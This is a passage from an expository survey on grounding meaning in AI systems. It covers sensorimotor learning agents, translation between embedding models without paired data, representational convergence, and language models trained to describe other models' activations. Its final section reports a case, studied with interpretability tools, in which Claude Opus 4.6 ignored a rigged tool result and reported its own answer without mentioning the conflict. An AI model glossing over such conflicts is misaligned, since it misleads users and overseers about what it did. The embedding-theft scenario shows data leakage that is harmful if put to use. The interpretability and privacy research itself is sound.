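Choe and Bhamidipati let the agent shift its window one step in any of eight directions. Suppose the window is centred on a line at 45°, so the second detector is active. If the agent steps up and to the right, the window stays centred on the line and the same detector stays active. If it steps to the right, the window is no longer centred on the line and the detector switches off. Only two of the eight movements leave the signal unchanged.

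| Active detector | Movements that keep it active |
|---|---|
| First (0°) | right, left |
| Second (45°) | up-right, down-left |
| Third (90°) | up, down |
| Fourth (135°) | up-left, down-right |

A straight line looks the same at every point along its length, so the movements that keep the agent's internal signal the same are those in the direction of the line. The agent can therefore learn the line's direction without seeing the line, by looking for movements that don't change the signal.

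The agent keeps a table with a row for each detector and a column for each movement. The entries start as random numbers between 0 and 1. After each step, the agent compares its signal with the previous one. If the signal is unchanged, the entry for that detector and movement rises by 0.01 times the number of unchanged steps in a row, so on the fifth such step it rises by 0.05. If the signal has changed, the entry falls by 0.01 times the number of changes in a row. The agent chooses its movements according to the entries.

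Choe and Bhamidipati trained the agent on four 51-by-51-pixel images, each containing a single line, for up to 500 steps per image. In every row of the final table, the two highest entries were the movements along the line. The trained agent followed a line to its end and then turned back. The entries for opposite directions differed by at most 0.01, and this difference, which the researchers had not designed in, kept the agent moving one way instead of jittering back and forth.

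### Photographs and a webcam

In photographs, edges are short and often curved, and several detectors may respond to the same edge. Choe and Smith (2006), in *Motion-Based Autonomous Grounding*, called the earlier learning rule ad hoc and replaced it with a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their reward uses the responses of all the detectors. If **r**ₜ is the list of responses at step *t*, scaled to length 1, the reward is the product of successive lists:

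reward = **r**ₜ · **r**ₜ₊₁.

This means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With two detectors, if the values stay at (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the maximum. If they change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6), the result is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and if they change to (−0.6, −0.8), it is −1. An agent could always earn the maximum by standing still, so the rules force it to move at every step.

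Choe and Smith trained agents with 8, 16 and 32 detectors on a photograph of leaves spreading out from a centre. The learned tables were close to the ideal, and the agents' gaze followed the edges of the leaves. In *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States* (2007), Choe, Yang and Eng used a simpler learning rule with the same reward. They trained an agent on an artificial image of crossing lines, then trained agents with eight detectors and 16 directions on four photographs, for 200,000 steps each.

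On the artificial image, the final table nearly matched the ideal one. Most rows were also right for the photographs, but some were wrong, such as the row for 112° in a picture of ducks. The gaze followed an edge until the edge curved away, and then drifted. The researchers also got a similar table using a webcam that could turn and tilt, placed in front of a house plant in an office.

These results depend on a suitable step size. If a step is longer than the edge, no movement preserves the signal. If it is very short, successive views are almost identical, so every movement preserves the signal and the reward does not help the agent choose between them. The researchers fixed the step at 7 pixels, in a window 31 pixels wide.

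### What the agent has learned

The agent ends up pairing detectors with movements. Choe and colleagues argue that the movement is the meaning of the internal state. One objection is that the agent would first have to understand its own movements, and they reply that it only needs to be able to perform them. More cautiously, the agent has learned which movements leave each internal state unchanged. This lets it follow an edge, but doesn't give it a word for "diagonal" or the idea that there are lines in the world.

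A person needs additional information to put the agent's knowledge into words. In slides titled *Autonomous Semantic Grounding Through Sensorimotor Learning* (2016), Choe describes an agent that learned its detectors and its table at the same time. The table looked disordered until the researchers sorted its rows by the direction each detector responded to, which they could do because they could see the detectors from outside. The order of the rows made no difference to the agent, like the swapped labels in Program C.

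Even a perfect table can fit two sets of labels. Suppose an engineer flips the camera's image from left to right and rewires the controls so that the command "right" moves the camera left. The second detector now responds to lines that slope the other way in the room. But the commands "up-right" and "down-left" now move the gaze along those lines, so the agent learns the same table as before. The table can't show whether the second detector stands for a line that rises to the right or one that falls to the right. An outsider has to check the wiring to choose between these labels.

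Theoretical work on learning agents has found similar limits. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) shows how to recover unseen actions, under certain conditions, from recordings of several people acting differently, but only up to a permutation of the action labels. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) considers worlds in which two hidden states produce the same observations, like two rooms that look identical. In such worlds, two models that are not relabellings of each other can give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever actions the agent takes. An agent can therefore rule out many explanations by acting and still be left with more than one.

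Choe emphasises that what an agent can learn also depends on the movements available to it. If the agent could move only left, right, up and down, every movement would switch off both the 45° and the 135° detectors. Their rows in the table would then be the same, so the agent could not tell the two detectors apart by this method.

Some internal states have no matching movement. Choe and colleagues expect the method to work for touch, but not for colour, because no pattern of movement corresponds to a shade of red. Smell is also difficult, since moving can make an odour stronger or weaker but doesn't distinguish one odour from another.

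Human perception offers some support for the general idea. In experiments by Paul Bach-y-Rita, blind people wore a grid of vibrating points connected to a video camera. They had something like visual perception when they moved the camera themselves, but not when they received the signals passively. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of turning one's head, which changes a sound's timing and loudness at each ear and so helps locate its source.

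### Learning without a reward or known sensors

Choe's agents had ready-made line detectors and a reward chosen by their designers. Laflaquière's *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (2018) removes both. The simulated agent has 25 light sensors in random positions, each of which converts brightness into a signal by its own unknown formula. Suppose one sensor doubles the brightness and another multiplies it by −3 and adds 5. A uniform grey patch with brightness 0.5 then produces the signals 1 and 3.5. The two signals differ, but neither changes as the sensors move within the patch, so the agent can recognise uniformity by moving.

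The agent tries 1,000 random movements on each visual pattern and records how its signals change. It then counts the independent directions of movement that change the signals. If there are none, the pattern is uniform. If there is one, the pattern is an edge, which runs in the direction that leaves the signals unchanged. If there are two, every movement changes the signals. The method found the direction of the edge correctly in simulations with 2,000 smooth gradients and 2,000 sharper edges.

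Statistics of still images could show that edges are common, but Laflaquière argues that a person would still have to interpret the result. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, similarly argue that an agent cannot discover the symmetries of its environment from still observations alone. However, Laflaquière's simulations had no noise, returned the sensors to the same spot after every movement, and didn't deal with different scenes that produce the same signals.

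### Bridge hypotheses

To predict the world, an agent needs a theory of the world and a theory of how the world produces the signals the agent receives, not just a pairing of signals and movements. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, calls the second theory a bridge hypothesis. The post belongs to work on naturalized induction, the problem of designing a reasoner that can treat its own computations as processes in the world it is reasoning about.

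Its example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives a stream of cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M). Cai assumes that it is the black centre tile in a three-by-three grid. Each tile is black, white or grey and changes according to its non-diagonal neighbours. Cai also assumes that the colours come in groups of four, which show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has received so far.

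Under Hypothesis A, cyan always means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey. The laws of the grid are then complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile. Under Hypothesis B, the only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, but the bridge is more complicated because a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

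| Colours received | Tiles under A (south, west, north, east) | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|
| CYYM | black, white, white, grey | the same |
| CYYY | black, white, white, white | the same |
| CYCM | black, white, black, grey | black, white, grey, grey |
| CYYY | black, white, white, white | the same |

The hypotheses also differ about the corner tiles, which Cai can't perceive. By the last row, the upper-right corner is grey under both, but the upper-left corner is grey only under B. If we apply the laws once more, that extra grey tile affects the west side of the grid, so Hypothesis B predicts CMCM next and Hypothesis A predicts CYCM. One more observation would let Cai decide between them, but until then Cai has to weigh a simple bridge with complicated laws against a complicated bridge with simple laws.

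Bensinger warns against giving either part too much freedom. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some part of its experience. Putnam's rock argument and the unrestricted alignment maps depend on the same freedom. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own perceptions. Bensinger doesn't settle how to weigh the two kinds of complexity.

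An AI system that examined its own transistors under a microscope would find positive and negative voltages, but would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to the 1 it finds by introspection. It could test this by storing a 1 and looking at the transistor, provided it already had a reliable way to relate the microscope's image to its own perceptions. Designers could instead write the answer into the system as a certainty, but Bensinger opposes this because the designers are not certain themselves and the hardware may change. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains a later mathematical approach to naturalized induction in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

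### Tracking the same thing in many environments

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (Armstrong, 2018) proposes a test that an outside observer can apply to any agent. Within a set of environments, an internal variable X is a symbol for something in the world, x, if an observer who knows X can predict x well. Researchers could measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

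The set of environments matters because a variable can track something in one set but not in another. In a laboratory, the current in a thermostat's wire tracks the temperature closely. In ordinary life, somebody may leave the thermometer in the sun or connect a different wire. The thermostat's variable then tracks the current but not the room's temperature, so Armstrong considers "current" the better description of what the variable represents. A person who wants to know the temperature can move the thermometer into the shade, and so can track the temperature in more environments. A clever enough adversary could fool the person too, and no computable agent would track the temperature in every possible environment.

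Armstrong also describes a network trained to separate black cats from white dogs. For these animals, its output stands equally well for "cat" and for "black". If half the animals are cats, the output gives one bit about species and one bit about colour. If white cats and black dogs are then added until all four kinds are equally common, the output of a network that responds to colour still gives one bit about colour but none about species. With the mirrored camera, by contrast, no new scene would reveal the difference to the agent.

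The proposal makes "grounded" a measurable matter of degree, but it requires an observer who already knows the temperature or the species. It also doesn't test whether the agent uses the variable, so even the idle counter added to Program D would count as a symbol for parity. A reader's comment on the post objects that using variables assumes the problem is already solved. The commenter argues that a child understands a cup by using it long before learning the word, which then attaches to a meaning that is already there. This is close to Choe's position.

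### Built-in responses to inputs of unknown form

Some designers know which concept an agent should respond to, but not which of its internal states will represent that concept. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a beaver that grew up in a human home and built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught. Its genes could not simply have wired the instinct to particular nerve cells, because brains can adapt to unfamiliar inputs. For example, there is evidence that a newborn ferret's hearing area can learn to see if it receives signals from the eyes. Neural networks present a similar difficulty because each training run from a new random start produces different internal representations.

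The researchers turned this into a simple task. A network receives about two million images of single handwritten letters, which spell out English text from Wikipedia without spaces or punctuation. The researchers shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so knowing what letters look like doesn't help. The network never receives a label, but it must respond when five images in a row spell "fnord", a nonsense word.

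Its only built-in knowledge is a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. After a "t", for example, the next letter is "h" about 14% of the time. Training uses pairs of neighbouring images:

1. The network gives a probability for each of the 26 letters for the first image.
2. The table converts these into a prediction for the second image.
3. The network reads the second image directly.
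4. Training adjusts the network so that the prediction picks out the right second image from all those in the batch.

Let dᵢⱼ be the predicted probability that image *i* is letter *j*, and eᵢⱼ the probability that the network gives when it reads the image directly. The quantity that training reduces, averaged over all the images, is

−log Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ).

The fraction eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ is the chance of picking image *i* when choosing among the images that the network reads as letter *j*. If the network read every image the same way, the choice would be random, so the network can't succeed by ignoring the images.

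Single-letter frequencies would not be enough. The letters "l" and "h" each make up about 3.7% of the text, so swapping them would leave the frequencies almost unchanged. But the swap would not fit the table of letter pairs, in which "h" often follows "t".

| Test | Letter pairs | Best result with single-letter frequencies | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "fnord", handwritten letters | 99.9% | 69.1% | 50% |
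| Detecting "fnord", photographs as letters | 85.5% | 56.1% | 50% |
| Naming single handwritten letters | 82.1% | 4.5% | 3.85% |

In the second row, the researchers replaced the letters with photographs, such as apples for "a" and beds for "f". On single handwritten letters, the network was almost as accurate as an identical one trained with labels, which scored 82.3%. The method also recognised 2,000 other trigger words, including some that never appeared in the training text, with an average accuracy of 99.1% on handwritten letters. Grouping the images by appearance alone was only 29% accurate, even with the best possible names for the groups.

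Training usually got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so the researchers started from 64 random networks and kept the one with the lowest training error. They also gave the detector the share of test sequences that were "fnord", and took the table and the training text from the same source. The method might fail if the learner's text had different letter patterns from the table. A similar table for a vocabulary of 30,000 words would need 900 million entries.

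Choe's agent learns what its states mean without human words, whereas Pickett's network starts with the human labels and has to find the states that fit them. Pickett's network succeeds because no two English letters can swap places without changing the pair frequencies. If two could, the table would fit both assignments equally well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that shared structure might ground words more generally. Matching the states of two models by their structure alone relies on the same idea.

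## Translating between two models without a dictionary

Researchers can match two models by structure, much as Pickett's network matched images to a table of letter pairs, with one model taking the place of the table. An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two encoders of different design may turn the same sentence into lists with nothing obvious in common. If both have embedded some of the same texts, those texts serve as a dictionary for fitting a translation from one encoder's lists to the other's.

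In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned a translation without a dictionary. Their motivating case is a stolen database. A thief has many embeddings from an unknown encoder, but neither the encoder nor the texts, and knows only that the texts are in English. The thief can embed any text with a second encoder. The only clue to the translation is how the embeddings lie relative to one another.

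### Four points and a square

Suppose one model stores four items at the points A (0, 0), B (3, 0), C (3, 4) and D (0, 1). A second model stores the same items rotated by a quarter turn, at W (−4, 3), X (0, 3), Y (−1, 0) and Z (0, 0), and nobody knows which points represent the same item. The distances between items are the same in both models, even though the coordinates differ.

| Distance | First model | Second model |
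|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to D | Y to Z |
| 3 | A to B | X to Z |
| 3.16 | B to D | X to Y |
| 4 | B to C | W to X |
| 4.24 | C to D | W to Y |
| 5 | A to C | W to Z |

The shortest and longest distances meet at A in the first model and at Z in the second, so Z corresponds to A. Then Y must correspond to D and W to C, which leaves X for B. Of the 24 ways to pair the points, only this one preserves all six distances.

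Suppose both models store the four seasons at the corners of a square, with each season next to the ones before and after it. Spring in the first model can be matched to any of the four corners in the second, and summer to either adjacent corner, which fixes the other two seasons. All eight matches preserve every distance. One of them matches each season to the next one, and nobody could detect this mistake from the distances alone.

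More items can remove the ambiguity. If both models also store "snow" just outside the winter corner, on the line through winter and summer, only two matches remain, because spring and autumn can still swap places. Adding "harvest" close to autumn leaves only one. Structure therefore fixes meaning only up to the symmetries of the structure, and a large, irregular collection has few symmetries. However, the structures of real models never match exactly. If the differences between them are larger than the irregularities that rule out a wrong match, the wrong match may fit better than the right one.

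Even a unique match only relates one set of points to another, so knowing that X corresponds to B doesn't help someone who doesn't know what B stands for. The thief can find out by embedding the word "snow" with the second encoder and seeing where it lands. If the thief couldn't use either encoder, even a perfect translation wouldn't reveal what the points stand for.

The same principle holds for any number of points in any number of dimensions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the fact that two centred sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a change of scale exactly when their inner products agree up to one common factor. A "rotation" here may include a reflection, as four of the eight matches for the square do.

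### How vec2vec learns a translation

Nobody can try every pairing of a million embeddings. In the thief's case there may be no pairing to find either, since the two encoders have embedded different texts. Jha and colleagues therefore train a neural network, vec2vec, that translates any embedding from one space into the other. Each encoder has an input adapter, which converts its embeddings into a shared space, and an output adapter, which converts them back. Between the adapters is a network that both encoders share. The translation from encoder 1 to encoder 2 is

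translation(x) = Out₂(Shared(In₁(x))).

Training combines four demands:

- **Adversarial training.** Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, where embeddings from the two encoders should look alike.
- **Reconstruction.** An embedding that enters the shared space and leaves through its own encoder's output adapter should come back unchanged.
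- **Cycle consistency.** An embedding should also come back unchanged after a translation into the other encoder's space and back again.
- **Preservation of distances.** Embeddings that are close to each other before translation should be equally close afterwards.

The seasons show why the translator must also preserve distances. Suppose it sends each corner of one square to a different corner of the other. There are 24 ways to do this. All of them produce the right set of points, so a discriminator can't tell them apart, and all of them can be undone, so they satisfy cycle consistency. Only eight preserve distances, and for the four irregular points only one does.

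Vec2vec needed every part that the researchers tested. When translating from the encoder GTE to the encoder GTR, the full method found the right match 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 0% when they removed any one of the constraint on distances, the cycle-consistency constraint or the discriminators in the shared space.

### What the translations recovered

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, one for each encoder, from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. They tested the translators on batches of 8,192 new embeddings. A translation counted as correct if the closest of the 8,192 genuine embeddings in the target space came from the same text.

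Five text encoders can be paired for translation in 20 directions. Six were easy because GTE, E5 and Stella all descend from BERT, and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, while vec2vec was right 82% to 100% of the time. Standard matching algorithms scored about 0% in these 14 directions, even though they had the easier task of matching embeddings of the same texts. Translation also worked between GTE and a Qwen encoder 37 times its size, with 92% and 88% accuracy in the two directions when choosing among 1,024 candidates.

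The next test used texts unlike the training data. The researchers used 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records, without training the translators again.

| Translation | Questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to Granite | 95% | 94% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
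| E5 to GTR | 82% | 80% | 1% |

A thief cares more about what the texts say than about the matching score. To guess a tweet's topic, the researchers embedded 19 topic names with the known encoder and chose the name closest to the tweet's translated embedding. This worked for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as often as when they used a single encoder for both tweets and topics, so translation lost little accuracy, but the guessing method was weak even without it. For medical records, they looked for a correct diagnosis among the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. Between encoders of different descent, they found one for 9% to 36% of the records, compared with 76% to 100% when a single encoder embedded both.

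They also applied an existing method that turns embeddings back into text. For an email to John about trades, it produced a sentence about future transactions and "John G". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original email. Depending on the pair of encoders, the answer was yes for up to 80% of 50 company emails. Even a small leak counted, so this doesn't mean that a thief could read 80% of the emails, but a company still can't treat stored embeddings as anonymous just because its encoder is secret.

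vec2vec often failed with CLIP, a model trained on images together with their captions. Translation into CLIP's space was right at most 35% of the time, and for GTE and E5 it was right 1% of the time or less. The method also needs plenty of data. With 50,000 embeddings from GTE it reached 81%, but with 10,000 it reached only 1%.

The most serious weakness is that training often fails. Three of 15 training runs between unrelated encoders reached 80% accuracy, though the runs differed only in their random starting weights. Jha and colleagues trained several translators and kept the best. A thief without any matched texts has no direct way to check which run is best.

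### From captions to photographs

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, replaced adversarial training with a search for a single rotation. Their method, GeoWarP, first matches rough groups and then individual items:

1. Divide a sample from each model's embeddings into 30 clusters.
2. Pair the clusters so that clusters that are similar in one model are similar in the other.
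3. Repeat this 30 times with new samples, and use the average result for a first guess at which individual items correspond.
4. Find the rotation that best fits this guess, use the rotation to improve the pairing, and continue to alternate between the two.

The second step is the four-point puzzle again, but with 30 points. The clusters give the search a starting point, without which it gets stuck in bad solutions.

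Schnaus and colleagues measure the share of candidates that are closer to a translated embedding than its true match is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across ten pairs of text encoders, GeoWarP averaged 0.0000 and vec2vec averaged 0.41. The averages include failed training runs, which probably explains part of the difference from Jha's results. GeoWarP's success also shows that translating between text encoders takes only a rotation, not a complicated network.

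The researchers then tried to connect seven vision models to three language models, using photographs and captions from a standard collection. GeoWarP never received a photograph paired with its caption. Its average score was 0.154, meaning that about 154 of every 1,000 captions would be closer to a photograph than the correct caption. When the captions came from a different collection, the average was 0.236. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, scored 0.0006.

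The unpaired match is therefore coarse. It sorts small photographs into ten classes with 47.4% accuracy, where chance is 10%, but usually fails to identify the right caption. A small dictionary improves it quickly. In a test with one pair of models, most competing methods needed 100 to 500 matched examples to equal the score GeoWarP got with none.

GeoWarP also matched brain scans of different people, with a score of 0.033, and two kinds of genetic measurement on blood cells, with a score of 0.089. Across seven fields of science, its success depended heavily on centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which explained 69% of the variation in its results. CKA compares one model's table of similarities between items with another's, and equals 1 when the tables are proportional. But calculating CKA requires knowing which items correspond, so researchers can't yet tell in advance whether two unpaired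 collections are similar enough to match.

### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain similarities of this kind. They suggested that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality, whether the models learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and it compares data such as a photograph and its caption to shadows of the same scene.

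Their test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten images. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Having the same nearest neighbours is a weaker condition than having the same distances. If we move C from (3, 4) to (6, 4) in the four-point example, three of the six distances change, but each point keeps the same nearest neighbour. The minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all four points, also stays the same. It still links A to D, A to B and B to C. The tree describes how the whole collection is connected, which is a question of topology, but doesn't record how long the links are.

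*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence that models converge came from the way researchers measured similarity. CKA scores rise with the length of a model's embeddings, even when the embeddings are random. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how high the score rose by chance. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances between neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on which items are near each other.

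*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. The paper compared the minimum spanning trees of 204 pairs of vision and language models, with the same correction for chance. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. A second test gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. The overlap fell to 35% of its original value when a difference of about 10% cut the weight to roughly a third, and to 5.5% when a difference of about 1% did. Stricter rules must lower the score, but they also flattened the rise with model size, so larger models are not converging on the same distances.

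Even the agreement on neighbours looks weaker in a larger collection. In a set of 1,024 varied images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a set of millions, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8% among 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared 35% to 62% in large collections, so the low figure reflects a difference between images and text.

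Agreement between images and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. In the original test, the ten nearest items were about 1% of the collection, so the test measured broad categories. The studies by Gröger and You used the same 1,024 items and have the same limitation. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones no longer followed the original trend when ranked by reasoning or general knowledge. More detailed captions improved the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

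Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models won't close the gap between vision and language representations. They report that no linear map can align existing ones, and trace the mismatch to the data. GeoWarP's rotations are linear maps, but the matches they produce are coarse, so they are compatible with this result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, mathematically order the competing measures from loose to strict. The hypothesis claims full convergence, which is at the strict end, but the original evidence shows shared neighbours, which are near the loose end, so it supports a much weaker claim.

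*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, arguing that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about, so researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared picture of the world. In the square of seasons, for example, the labels can be wrong even when the similarity is perfect.

### Shared representations and shared steps

Two systems can store the same thing and still compute it differently, as Program B and the transformers that Liu and colleagues studied do with a count of ones. Their final counts would translate perfectly, but the translation would reveal nothing about the steps that produced them. vec2vec and GeoWarP also compare only finished embeddings. Testing for a shared algorithm, for example by swapping activations between networks, requires examining the computation that follows.

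Murphy and Brostow take a step in that direction by studying how activations affect a model's output. At a chosen layer, they calculate for each word the direction in which a small push does most to make the model produce that word. If *J* is the average table of how the final layer responds to small changes at the chosen layer, and *u* is the list of weights that scores the word at the output, the direction is

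v = Jᵀu,

where Jᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. They then fit one rotation between two models' directions on some words and test it on others.

In one test, researchers took the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from a language model trained only on text, subtracted "dog" from "elephant", and rotated the result into the activation space of a model that answers questions about images. When they added the rotated direction to the activations for the half of a picture that showed a dog, the second model reported an elephant there. This worked 92% of the time across four language models and several pairs of objects. The image model's own directions worked every time.

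The image model had learned from images and text together, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Directions from language models raised the score of the right class in all of them, but the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own directions, and much of it went to related classes. They found no such agreement in vision models that learn without labels, such as DINOv2, although these models do share neighbours with language models. The result extends the hypothesis to the effects of representations, at least for models trained to produce words or categories. They did not examine the steps between a push and its effect.

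Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for shared reasoning in 16 language models on 800 problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would be right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers, so the models share this information but hardly depend on it.

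Some of the similarity comes from the models' common design. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike by this measure. It is unclear how much similarity drops in the later layers. Another comparison by Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, while Murphy and Brostow found 0.76 for the late layers of language models when they compared individual words. These studies used different inputs and grouped the layers differently, so although their results support a difference between shared representations and shared reasoning, they don't give a single figure for its size.

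## Language models trained to describe activations in words

Translating between two models' embeddings produces numbers that a person still has to put into words. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to take the activations of another model, or of a copy of themselves, and answer questions about those activations in English. Researchers call the trained model a decoder, an oracle or a verbalizer, and "describer" here means any of the three.

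### A program's memory without names

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from readable source code. The network's weights correspond to the instructions, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the program's memory. The memory contains only unlabeled numbers, so a reverse engineer has to work out which of them form a variable and what that variable represents. Olah notes that a line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, and that their meaning ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses them.

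A stored 1 means "odd so far" in program A and "even so far" in program C, so the meaning can't be determined from the memory alone. Activations pose the same problem on a larger scale. Olah's approach splits them into parts that people can understand separately. A describer instead receives the raw numbers and has to learn both the variables and their meanings in training. It is therefore a learned state map that outputs sentences. Because it is far more flexible than the maps that matched algorithms to untrained models, a good answer from it needs careful checking.

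### Training on questions and answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a describer that started as a copy of the model under study, the target. According to the version published in 2026, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" in front of an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" and recorded the target's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about how the target would behave, for example that it would speak like a pirate. They then trained the describer to answer these questions when given the activations, using 16,732 examples.

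If the describer received the activations for the instruction itself, it could get the answer just by recovering the word "pirate", because each activation still carries traces of its own word. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only the activations for the question about the sky, into which attention had already copied information about the pirate. The activations came from layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and entered the describer at its first layer, so all of its layers could process them.

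At test time, the target had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular person, and the describer received only the activations for the user's messages. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the whole conversation except the hidden instruction. The describer's accuracy was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's on a list of 25 scientists, and 2.7 points higher on an easier list. In one conversation, the target played the mathematician Claude Shannon and hinted at codebreaking, which fitted Alan Turing just as well, so Shannon could be identified from the activations but not from the text.

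Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested describers on tasks very unlike their training. They used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, taken from Pan's data;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that come before or after the ones whose activations the describer receives.

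The last kind needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples.

The describer's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. If **h** is the describer's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer, and **v** is the activation from the target, the new value is

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|,

where the bars mean length. Suppose **h** is (3, 4), which has length 5, and **v** is (0, 20). The formula shrinks **v** to (0, 5) and adds it, giving (3, 9). A target activation of (0, 40) would give the same result, so the describer receives the direction of an activation but not its length. Pan and colleagues had replaced **h** completely. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the describer's activations grew excessively during training.

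### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two models together at Anthropic. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation **h**. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate **ĥ** of the activation. Training rewards both for making the estimate close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

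FVE = 1 − (average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²) / (average of |**h** − **m**|²),

where **m** is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed **m** would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies of the target write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by another model, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

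In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, a sum with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that stored answer. The researchers then traced which internal features contributed to the output and found one for "ends with 91" that was already active while the model read the problem.

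These descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that appeared in the descriptions for several neighbouring positions in the text were more likely to be true.

### Three possible sources of an answer

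Suppose a target reads a phrase about Italy, and a describer that receives the target's activations answers that the currency is the euro. The target may have recalled the euro and stored it in those activations. The describer may instead have recovered the word "Italy" from the activations and supplied the euro itself, or guessed from the question. The answer reflects the target's knowledge only in the first case.

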